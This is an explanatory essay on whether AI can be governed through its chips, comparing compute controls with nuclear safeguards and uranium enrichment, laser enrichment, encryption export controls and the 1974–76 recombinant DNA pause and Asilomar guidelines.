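# Comparing AI with cloning, gene editing, lasers and autonomous weapons: can AI be governed through its hardware?

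## What it means to govern a technology through its hardware

Governing a technology through its hardware means restricting, registering or monitoring the physical equipment or material needed to build or use it. The standard example is nuclear technology, where governments track uranium and the plants that enrich it. For artificial intelligence (AI), the equipment is the specialised chips that supply computing power, or "compute". The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but how far this approach can go is disputed. Much of the dispute relies on comparisons with other technologies. Supporters cite uranium, while sceptics can cite encryption software, which the American government tried and failed to contain over two decades.

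### Making and running an AI model

The AI models now in general use are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers choose the network's design and gather data, much of it text and images from the internet. During training, chips run the data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each step to improve the network's predictions, such as which word comes next in a sentence. Developers measure the computation in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The total for a training run rises with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developers reuse it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute), which skilled people must combine.

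Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, means using chips to compute an answer to a question with the weights fixed. One copy of a large model needs far less hardware to run than it took to train, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' 2024 estimate. But a popular service runs a great many copies at once, so most AI compute goes into inference. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

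Developers buy so much compute because it has reliably improved their models. For a given design, a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power law as compute grows, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same proportion. The model's abilities are harder to forecast, and particular skills can appear suddenly. The compute behind notable systems doubled about every six months in the years to 2024, growing by a factor of some 350 million over 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled much more slowly, every two years or a little longer. The rest of the growth came from spending on ever larger clusters.

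### Why the chips

One reason to start with chips is that the other inputs to AI are harder to control. Data, algorithms and finished weights are information. Once someone publishes a paper or a file, others can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Researchers call this the copy problem. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit how far a state may control it.

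Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that follow from this or go with it. First, chips are detectable in large numbers. A leading AI supercomputer in early 2024 had tens of thousands of chips, drew as much power as tens of thousands of American households and sat in a building the size of several football fields. Second, chips are excludable, since whoever holds them can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging them. Third, their number and speed are easy to measure. Fourth, very few firms can make them. One manufacturer produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and some steps in the supply chain had a single supplier. By comparison, the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, had between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

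A government that controlled the chips could see who is building large systems, steer compute towards some developers and away from others, and enforce rules about what they build. The paper's nineteen authors disagree about which such measures would be desirable.

Hardware offers less control over AI than the list of properties suggests. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing. Finding that out requires the owner to monitor and report their use, which raises privacy problems. Control over chips also weakens sharply once a model's weights are published or stolen, because anyone who obtains them can skip training and needs only enough hardware for inference. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a serious flaw in the comparison with uranium. They also expect better methods and cheaper chips to make many capabilities, including risky ones, achievable on hardware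 that nobody governs. On that view, control over compute delays the spread of a capability and affects who gets it, but may not prevent it from spreading.

### What an argument from analogy needs

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI and traces their influence from research to legislation and court rulings. Some analogies only explain or suggest an idea, but others are used to support a conclusion, and those need checking.

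The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target probably has it too. For AI hardware, the argument is that uranium and AI chips are both expensive and hard to produce, and controls on uranium have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so controls on chips will slow the spread of dangerous AI.

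The strength of an argument from analogy depends on which features of the known case produce the result, so counting similarities can mislead badly. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold hinders life. The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, asks for a clear connection in the source (the known case) between the known similarities and the further feature being inferred. He also asks that the target (the case being argued about) have no critical difference that would break that connection.

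A precedent for controlling one technology applies to another only if both share the property that made the earlier control succeed or fail. Other differences can be irrelevant. For example, the fact that chips give off no radiation doesn't affect whether a small state could afford to make them, but it matters a great deal to a customs officer looking for smuggled ones.

One objection to this strict rule is that an analogy can be reasonable without a causal account. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and reasonably guessed from the list alone that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. But Franklin was proposing an experiment. A government choosing a system of control can seldom run a cheap trial first, so it has more need to know why the earlier control worked.

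Five questions pick out the properties that most often decide the matter. In short form they concern scarce input, visibility, separability, demand and copying.

1. Does the technology need a scarce physical input? Nobody can build a uranium bomb without highly enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to make.
2. Can outsiders see the activity? Seismographs pick up an underground nuclear test, while no instrument picks up a person encrypting a file at home.
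3. Can an inspector tell harmful use from harmless use? The same encryption method protects a bank transfer and a spy's message.
4. How much do capable actors want it? The Soviet Union wanted a nuclear weapon enough to test one in 1949, ending a monopoly that some American policymakers had expected to last indefinitely.
5. Once made, can it be copied? A stolen centrifuge is one centrifuge; a stolen file of model weights can become any number of files.

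Separability is easy to confuse with being "dual-use". A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful or military uses, and almost every technology in this debate is one. Some dual-use technologies still have a usable line between those uses. For uranium, the degree of enrichment separates ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material. AI has no equally good measure. Regulators have used the total compute of a training run, but that is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a capable model has a far wider range of uses than uranium.

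### The RAND study of four precedents

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases because they differed from one another and because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), others wanted the openness of the early Internet, and others wanted a moratorium like the one biologists once observed. Four cases chosen for these reasons cannot show how often control through hardware works in general, but they can show what it depended on in each case.

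The study sums up the characteristics most relevant to governance as follows.

| | Genetic engineering | Encryption | Internet | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses a risk to safety or security | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts as dual-use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard for new developers to enter | No | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Has physical assets that someone can control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

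The odd-looking "No" for genetic engineering under dual use reflects the biotechnology policies of the mid-1970s, as a footnote explains, and Vermeer sets biological weapons aside as a separate subject. The table has no column for AI. This is sensible because the study treats AI as a group of technologies whose properties may change, but it leaves the reader to make the hardest judgement, which is how AI fits the table's criteria. The table also has no row for demand or copying.

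The bottom row matters most for hardware control. Vermeer finds that nonphysical assets, such as knowledge and software, are far harder to govern than physical ones. Secrecy and classification are often necessary but rarely enough, and successful systems focus mostly on things that inspectors can monitor. Leaked nuclear secrets could not be made secret again, and a determined research programme could reach the same knowledge unaided, so states concentrated on fissionable material, weapons tests and missiles. American export controls could not stop encryption algorithms and software from spreading. Vermeer advises caution about any scheme for governing AI that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

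Encryption gets a "No" in that row and the Internet a "Yes", although both run on computers. Governments gained partial control of the Internet through the physical assets that carry it. Encryption software runs on almost any machine, so hardware gave them no comparable control. Governments can control an activity through hardware only if it depends on equipment they can single out. AI meets this condition only in part, because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, but the resulting model is a file.

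The study therefore gives its advice for AI as three scenarios. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor, parts of the nuclear system could be useful, perhaps including an "IAEA for AI". This would require rival states to agree on the danger and be able to share the benefits without building their own research programmes. If AI poses minimal risks, governments could fund research and leave most rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet. The third scenario, in which AI is both dangerous and easy to develop, is the difficult one. Governments would be tempted to impose strict controls, but the record on encryption suggests that they would damage their own industries without stopping determined users. Vermeer prefers something closer to the governance of genetic engineering here, with trusted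 scientific bodies building agreement on norms, but concedes that agreement may not be possible.

Vermeer concludes that AI is like all four precedents and none of them. In the scenarios, the closest precedent depends on the resources needed to produce a capability, which may change over time. A capability that only a few well-funded developers can produce at first resembles the nuclear case. If the compute needed to reproduce it keeps falling, it becomes more like encryption.

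### Can an analogy help where the technologies differ?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history or policy for lessons about AI. Hatz found them by searching academic databases, the web and the reference lists of works already selected. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works justify the comparison by the scale of possible harm, the dual-use nature of both technologies and their strategic importance. They also readily acknowledge differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of the danger.

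Critics see such differences as a reason to drop the analogy. Hatz replies that much of its value never depended on close similarity. It provides concepts for thinking about strategy and warnings about what will not work, and it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss.

The claim about widening the range holds up best. In the years after 1944, serious people discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. This shows that such ideas can be taken seriously in a crisis, which is true even if uranium and software have little in common. It is not evidence that a similar plan for AI would succeed, and the nuclear plans failed.

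Whether a borrowed concept requires the two cases to be similar depends on how it is used. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates predictive from conceptual reasoning by analogy, and people easily slide from one to the other. One work in Hatz's review, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other and so neither attacked. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival powers could sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, and the threat deters each of them from a bid for dominance. The concept is harmless and possibly helpful as vocabulary, but using it to predict that states will hold back requires demanding similarities to the Cold War. Rivals must be able to find and disable the relevant data centres, and each must believe that the other side would do it.

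Warnings drawn from a past failure also depend on the two cases being similar. Toby Ord, another author in the review, argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind. His argument works only if ideas leak from AI laboratories much as they leaked from Los Alamos. Hatz's case is stronger when a warning starts from a difference, such as the argument that IAEA-style inspection would struggle with software because it was designed for tangible material. Even then, the difference removes one reason to expect success but does not show that every agency for AI would fail, and the objection would apply only partly to an agency that inspected chips.

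The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Two technologies can differ in most respects and comparing them can still be informative, and Hatz allows that "some minimal commonality" helps. But to support a conclusion about what will work, they must share the particular cause at issue, however small a part of each case it is. The review cannot settle the matter either way, because a survey of works that use the analogy shows how they use it, not whether the lessons they draw are right.

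The cause of a failure can be hard to establish even in a case as well studied as the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, attribute the plan's failure to a Soviet belief that it would lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Someone drafting an AI treaty would learn from the first account to offer rivals better terms, and from the second to also reduce secrecy and start earlier, before relations sour.

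## Uranium enrichment, the model for controlling AI chips

Most of the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb lies in making a material whose atoms will split in a very fast chain reaction. Weapon builders have relied on two such materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which doesn't. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

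Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically alike and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent, so separating them is slow. Enrichment plants usually turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges faster than the speed of sound. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a second plant must extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent less than a tenth of its budget on research and most of the rest on factories.

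Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). On standard assumptions, about 6,000 SWU will turn natural uranium into 30 kilograms of 90 per cent material, enough for at least one bomb. American power plants use roughly 13 million SWU a year, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. A plant of ordinary commercial size could therefore make material for many bombs. It would need even less work if it started with the 5 per cent uranium it already makes, because most of the work of reaching 90 per cent is done by that point.

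### How safeguards work

Governments deal with this danger through safeguards, which are IAEA checks that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state declares its nuclear facilities and reports how much material each one holds. Inspectors then count fuel rods and containers, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's books. Nuclear Engineering International describes this as the agency's basic method. The books essentially record weight, and the agency's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium.

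Inspectors can't be in every plant all year, so they leave seals that show tampering and cameras that record long operations such as refuelling. They also compare buildings with the designs the state submitted and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. An additional protocol, which most states have accepted, lets them visit places beyond the declared facilities. In one year during the Covid-19 pandemic, the IAEA counted 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras, and 2,975 inspections and other field checks. The system is cheap for what it covers. In 2014 it cost 131 million euros from the agency's regular budget and about 32 million in extra contributions (IAEA, 2015).

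Export controls work alongside the inspections. Supplier states restrict sales of enrichment equipment and of the special steel and carbon fibre used in centrifuge rotors, which makes it harder for a state to build an undeclared plant.

Safeguards detect cheating but can't physically stop it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009 and later restarted work on uranium and plutonium. Since then, according to Georgia Tech, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. If inspectors returned, they could install new cameras, but they couldn't recover a complete record of where the material had been.

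### The forecast and the count

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the same press conference he raised the upper figure to 25 (both remarks are quoted in Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). By 1975 there were six, or seven with Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Six states have built a bomb since Kennedy spoke (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), but South Africa later dismantled its weapons, so today there are nine nuclear powers.

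This is the best record of any control in the debate about AI, but safeguards don't fully explain it. Kennedy was describing a fear, so the difference between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the controls achieved. Several countries that could have built a bomb, including West Germany and Japan, had American protection and therefore less reason to want one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also offered its members help with civilian nuclear power in return for staying unarmed.

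Most of the states that acquired the bomb did so outside the system. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and their agreements with the IAEA cover only particular facilities and material. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the shock led exporting states to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Much of the system grew through repairs like this one. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich adds that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. Several of the people involved at the start thought the spread of the bomb could not be stopped.

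### Centrifuge designs that leaked

Efforts to keep centrifuge designs secret failed early. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which built its enrichment programme on them. His network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The leaked centrifuge designs spread much as a computer file would, but countries still had to manufacture the machines, and export controls could make that slow and expensive. Libya had the drawings but needed thousands of precision parts from abroad. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipload of them on the way there, and Libya gave up its programme within months. Pakistan and Iran, with more engineers and more patience, got their plants running.

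### Laser enrichment and the shrinking plant

Laser enrichment threatens another part of the system, the ability to find enrichment plants. The Australian company Silex Systems invented the leading version, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). Uranium hexafluoride gas flows through a chamber, where an infrared laser tuned to a precise wavelength acts slightly more on the molecules containing uranium-235. Equipment downstream then collects gas that is slightly richer in those molecules. Each pass may separate more than a centrifuge does, so a plant might need fewer stages, less space and less electricity.

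NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant making 30 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year could be smaller than a basketball court. That is enough uranium for about one bomb a year. Commercial centrifuge plants often cover tens of thousands of square metres, but they are sized to fuel many reactors, and a small centrifuge plant is also fairly easy to hide. A laser plant has a further advantage for a cheat because, according to *SILEX*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, it would need high-power lasers and precision optics that ordinary industries also buy, whereas centrifuge programmes depend on special materials that exporters already control tightly.

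There are also reasons for doubt. Iraq and South Korea once ran secret laser programmes, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, but neither got a bomb from one. The article also suggests that laser processes may not suit production on the scale that weapons need. NTI thinks a covert programme would still require rare expertise. And although a smaller plant is harder to see, SILEX needs the same uranium gas as a centrifuge plant, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to divert some from facilities under inspection or produce it in secret.

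American regulators have dealt with the risk largely by deciding who should assess it. In 1999 the State Department prepared an assessment that supported bringing SILEX from Australia to the United States. In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, to require a proliferation assessment from every company applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The society argued that the relevant information was scattered through each application and that nobody put it together. In an American Physical Society (2010) report on the campaign, supporters cited the Khan network as a reason to expect leaks. Nearly 2,400 people wrote to the NRC in favour of the change.

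The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to require companies to assess proliferation risk when they apply to license an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It gave three reasons in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). Companies have no access to intelligence, so their assessments would be of little value. The State Department and other agencies already judge such risks. Existing rules on security, secrecy and accounting for nuclear material also protect each licensed plant. The commissioners did tell their staff to review those rules periodically for technologies that the NRC had not licensed before.

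That answer deals reasonably well with theft from an American plant, but less well with the possibility that a commercial success would prompt other governments to develop the method themselves. The NRC left that question to the President and Congress. Ryan Snyder, a physicist who studied laser enrichment at Princeton, focused on it in his 2016 assessment. According to Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016), he points out that older enrichment methods spread to other countries and expects laser enrichment to do the same if a commercial plant succeeds. CSIS still sees a need for a comprehensive public assessment, and complains that much of the debate relies on analyses of earlier laser experiments.

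Laser enrichment is now closer to a commercial test. On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed Global Laser Enrichment, which Silex Systems owns jointly with the Canadian uranium producer Cameco, to build a $1.76 billion plant near Paducah, Kentucky, as WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reports. The company had held a licence for a plant in North Carolina since 2012, but never built it and gave up the licence in 2021. It acquired the land near Paducah in 2024, applied for the new licence in June 2025 and announced a successful large-scale demonstration that September. The licence permits up to 6 million SWU a year and enrichment to no more than 8 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*. The plant would begin with depleted uranium left over from an old government facility next door.

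Global Laser Enrichment aims to start production by 2030 but has not yet made its final investment decision. In Grid's *Russia's war in Ukraine is boosting laser enrichment of uranium* (2022), Gregory Jaczko, a former NRC chairman, doubted that the technology would be ready for the market this decade. The demonstration has weakened that doubt but not removed it, because nobody has yet run the process at commercial scale.

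### The case for treating chips like uranium

People who want to control AI chips start from the Manhattan Project's division of labour between the physicists who designed the bomb and the factories that enriched the uranium. No government could watch every physicist in the world, so governments watch the enrichment factories. Likewise, the basic design of a large language model is public, and even if 99 per cent of AI researchers followed the rules, the rest could still build something dangerous if they had the chips.

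Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come out of a long industrial process with many specialised suppliers, and blocking one step can hold up every later one. Controls would not have to cover every processor, because AI training relies on a narrower class of chips that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, though these are also used for video games and cryptocurrency mining. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities, but they grant that both need finite physical inputs and that few actors have enough compute to build advanced models.

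The Libyan episode is better evidence for this argument than the small number of nuclear states, because many other factors helped keep that number low. Libya had obtained the knowledge but still needed equipment it couldn't make, which other governments could intercept. An AI developer that can use published methods but can't get advanced chips is in a similar position, at least until it finds other chips or someone gives it a finished model.

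### What chips do that uranium doesn't

In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, electricity and bombs. A government can monitor the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips, like electricity, serve thousands of businesses, including drug research, advertising and games. Closely controlling what the chips do could therefore mean monitoring the customers too, a loss of privacy that has no equivalent in nuclear power. A system with that much reach would also give great power to whoever ran it.

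Klyman and Piliero add that AI has no counterpart to the line between civil and military nuclear work. A system that helps chemists design medicines could help someone else design a nerve agent. Röhrlich's history gives supporters a fair but partial reply, because it shows that states had to negotiate the nuclear line and that most nuclear crises centred on disagreement about where it was. But the negotiators had something to measure. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, which an inspector could check with a sample. Inspectors couldn't use training compute, the nearest measure for AI, to distinguish a model meant for medicine from one meant for poison.

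Substitution is a harder objection for supporters to answer. No ordinary metal can replace uranium-235 in a bomb, and plutonium, the main alternative, is also under safeguards. But computation can run on many kinds of chip, though more slowly or at greater cost. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments cannot deny others any input to AI the way they can deny them fissile material. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese firms will eventually match the leading suppliers.

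Supporters answer that the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to make the substitutes costly for years. They could add that the critique overstates how scarce uranium is. Many countries mine it, but the capacity to enrich it is scarce. Enrichment is an industrial skill, like chipmaking, and Pakistan and Iran eventually acquired it. On this point the two cases differ mainly in degree. They differ more clearly in whether the material can be reused and whether the amount needed falls over time. Every bomb needs its own supply of fissile material, whereas a cluster of chips that has trained one model can train another. Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

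The comparison is weakest for the finished product. Nuclear accounting works because stolen material is missing from the store, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no shortfall to find. Klyman and Piliero also point out that further training can cheaply remove a released model's safety restrictions. Supporters of chip controls reply that this is a reason to act earlier, while the model doesn't yet exist and making it still requires a great many chips. That is sound as far as it goes, but it means chip controls must work before the first release or theft, whereas uranium remains a control point for every later bomb.

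AI Frontiers also points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This difference partly supports the case for chip controls. A uranium control that lets through enough for one bomb has failed badly, but a chip control that lets some chips through can still be worth having, because it may leave a rival with fewer or weaker systems. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can delay competitors. But that advantage disappears for any capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level. For example, if a model can give a terrorist group competent help with a biological weapon, it hardly matters that better models exist elsewhere.

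## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have combined from more than one source, often from different species. By 1973 a university biology laboratory could make it, without anything like a uranium enrichment plant. From July 1974, molecular biologists held off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous because a group of colleagues had asked them to. Vermeer prefers this precedent for AI that proves both dangerous and easy to develop.

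### How the method works and what its inventors feared

Bacteria defend themselves against foreign DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut it. Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis at Stanford found that one of these enzymes, which Herbert Boyer had isolated in San Francisco, leaves "sticky ends" that allow fragments from different organisms to join. By mid-1973, Boyer, Stanley Cohen and John Morrow had attached frog DNA to a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their main DNA, and put it into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the frog DNA too. Drugmakers now produce insulin in engineered microbes, as Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

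Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had faced these dangers earlier, when his group was preparing experiments with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make cultured human cells cancerous. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that the tumour genes could get into *E. coli* and from there into laboratory staff. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg postponed the experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

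Other biologists feared that altered bacteria would resist antibiotics or make toxins. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which probably couldn't survive outside the laboratory but might pass its new genes to hardier strains before it died. The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most people entering the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection (quoted in Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

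### From the letter to the guidelines

At a scientific meeting in June 1973, after Boyer described his enzyme, someone in the audience said that they could now put together any DNAs they wanted. The organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the risks. Those present agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee in April 1974. Time's *Doomsday* reports that scientists were by then requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Two committee members were ready to call for a broad moratorium, while others felt that any moratorium infringed a scientist's right to choose what to study.

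They settled on a short list. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter printed in *Science* on 26 July, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

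The eleven signers asked only that colleagues carefully weigh plans for a third, much larger group of experiments, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

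Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine, although many protested. In Britain, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the listed experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox from a London laboratory had killed two people the year before.

About 140 scientists (counts differ slightly), 16 journalists and a few lawyers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some scientists didn't want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the temporary halt became a permanent ban. Others thought governments would impose a ban if scientists seemed careless. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that participants were mostly "worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

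Berg later said the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions to match. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. A law professor pointed out that researchers could be liable for any harm and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the resulting scheme, which had four levels.

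| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions, each level adding to the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that ordinarily do not swap genes | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
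| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs inside; bacteria and plasmids that grow poorly outside |
| High | Work where the new organism could do severe harm | Airlocks; showers on leaving; filters or incinerators for exhaust air; rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids |

Participants judged some experiments too dangerous even for the top level of containment. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

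Turning this into official rules took until mid-1976. Many biologists thought an NIH committee's first draft was too lax. Berg criticised it, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened it in December 1975. The final guidelines set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

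The NIH then loosened its rules, moving many experiments to lower categories and permitting others that it had ruled out. Researchers had resumed work without any known escape, but that record alone would not have justified the change, since they had been taking precautions. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 provided better grounds, because scientists there reviewed experiments, drew on new work with weakened bacteria, and generally concluded that the feared "super pathogens" would not appear.

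### Why researchers complied

The field was small. Only 143 scientists had registered for the 1973 meeting. The signers of the letter included Boyer, Cohen and Berg, who were giving up experiments of their own. A biologist who ignored the letter would have had to publish to get credit, and the colleagues who had asked for restraint would then have found out.

Researchers also depended on one another for materials. One company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice that it had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments. At an American government institute, Andrew Lewis had tried to limit samples of his hybrid viruses to laboratories that could handle them safely. These measures amounted to weak controls on physical inputs, because a laboratory that had received a plasmid could grow more of it in bacteria. High-containment laboratories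 stayed scarce for longer, and Peterson thinks their cost and scarcity helped turn the Asilomar advice against the riskiest experiments into a ban in practice. But the experiments could be done without high containment, so the shortage held back only people who accepted the rules.

The rules had more force because the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold support. It had no legal power to regulate anyone else and too few staff to check compliance, so it relied on committees at the universities. Its control over grants explains why scientists followed the 1976 guidelines better than it explains why they followed the 1974 letter, because the NIH had no rules on the research for most of the pause. In those first months, scientists feared legislation. Congress considered several bills and passed none, although Cambridge, Massachusetts,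 adopted its own ordinance in 1977 after public hearings. The government later extended the guidelines to industry by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve recombinant products only if their makers had followed them.

The safety question was narrow enough for experts to answer. They needed to know whether an altered organism could escape, what it would do outside the laboratory, and how to stop it. They could test some of this and borrow methods from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs.

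The signers had also proposed a meeting within months, which made the request easier to accept. When the wait for guidelines entered a second year, scientists grew impatient. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, recalled a warning that they were "close to mutiny". They might well have stopped observing a longer pause, or one with no date for a decision.

Also, nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, so the claim that everyone complied can describe only researchers whose work others could see. A secret military laboratory could have ignored the letter without anyone knowing.

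There are also few similar cases to compare. In 1939 a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research, and by April 1940 physicists outside Germany, Italy and Japan had agreed to do so. They withheld results but did not stop the experiments. In 2015 the law professor Hank Greely discussed other possible examples in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*. He found a 2010 conference on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, but it apparently did not call for a research moratorium. The American government paused funding for some virus research in 2014, so that pause was not voluntary. A call to hold off editing human embryos was only weeks old when Greely wrote. He concluded that a couple of examples were too few to judge whether the Asilomar process works.

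### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar most dislike its narrow scope, which also made agreement possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, reminded participants at the start that they would not discuss whether the research should happen or how to keep it out of biological weapons. The historian Charles Weiner described the subject as "the means, not the ends" (quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, 2025). Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained in 1975 that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of humans (reprinted by Inf'OGM, another campaign site, 2025).

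The guest list was narrow too. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People, but he couldn't come. They turned down the younger member he suggested in his place because they wanted senior scientists.

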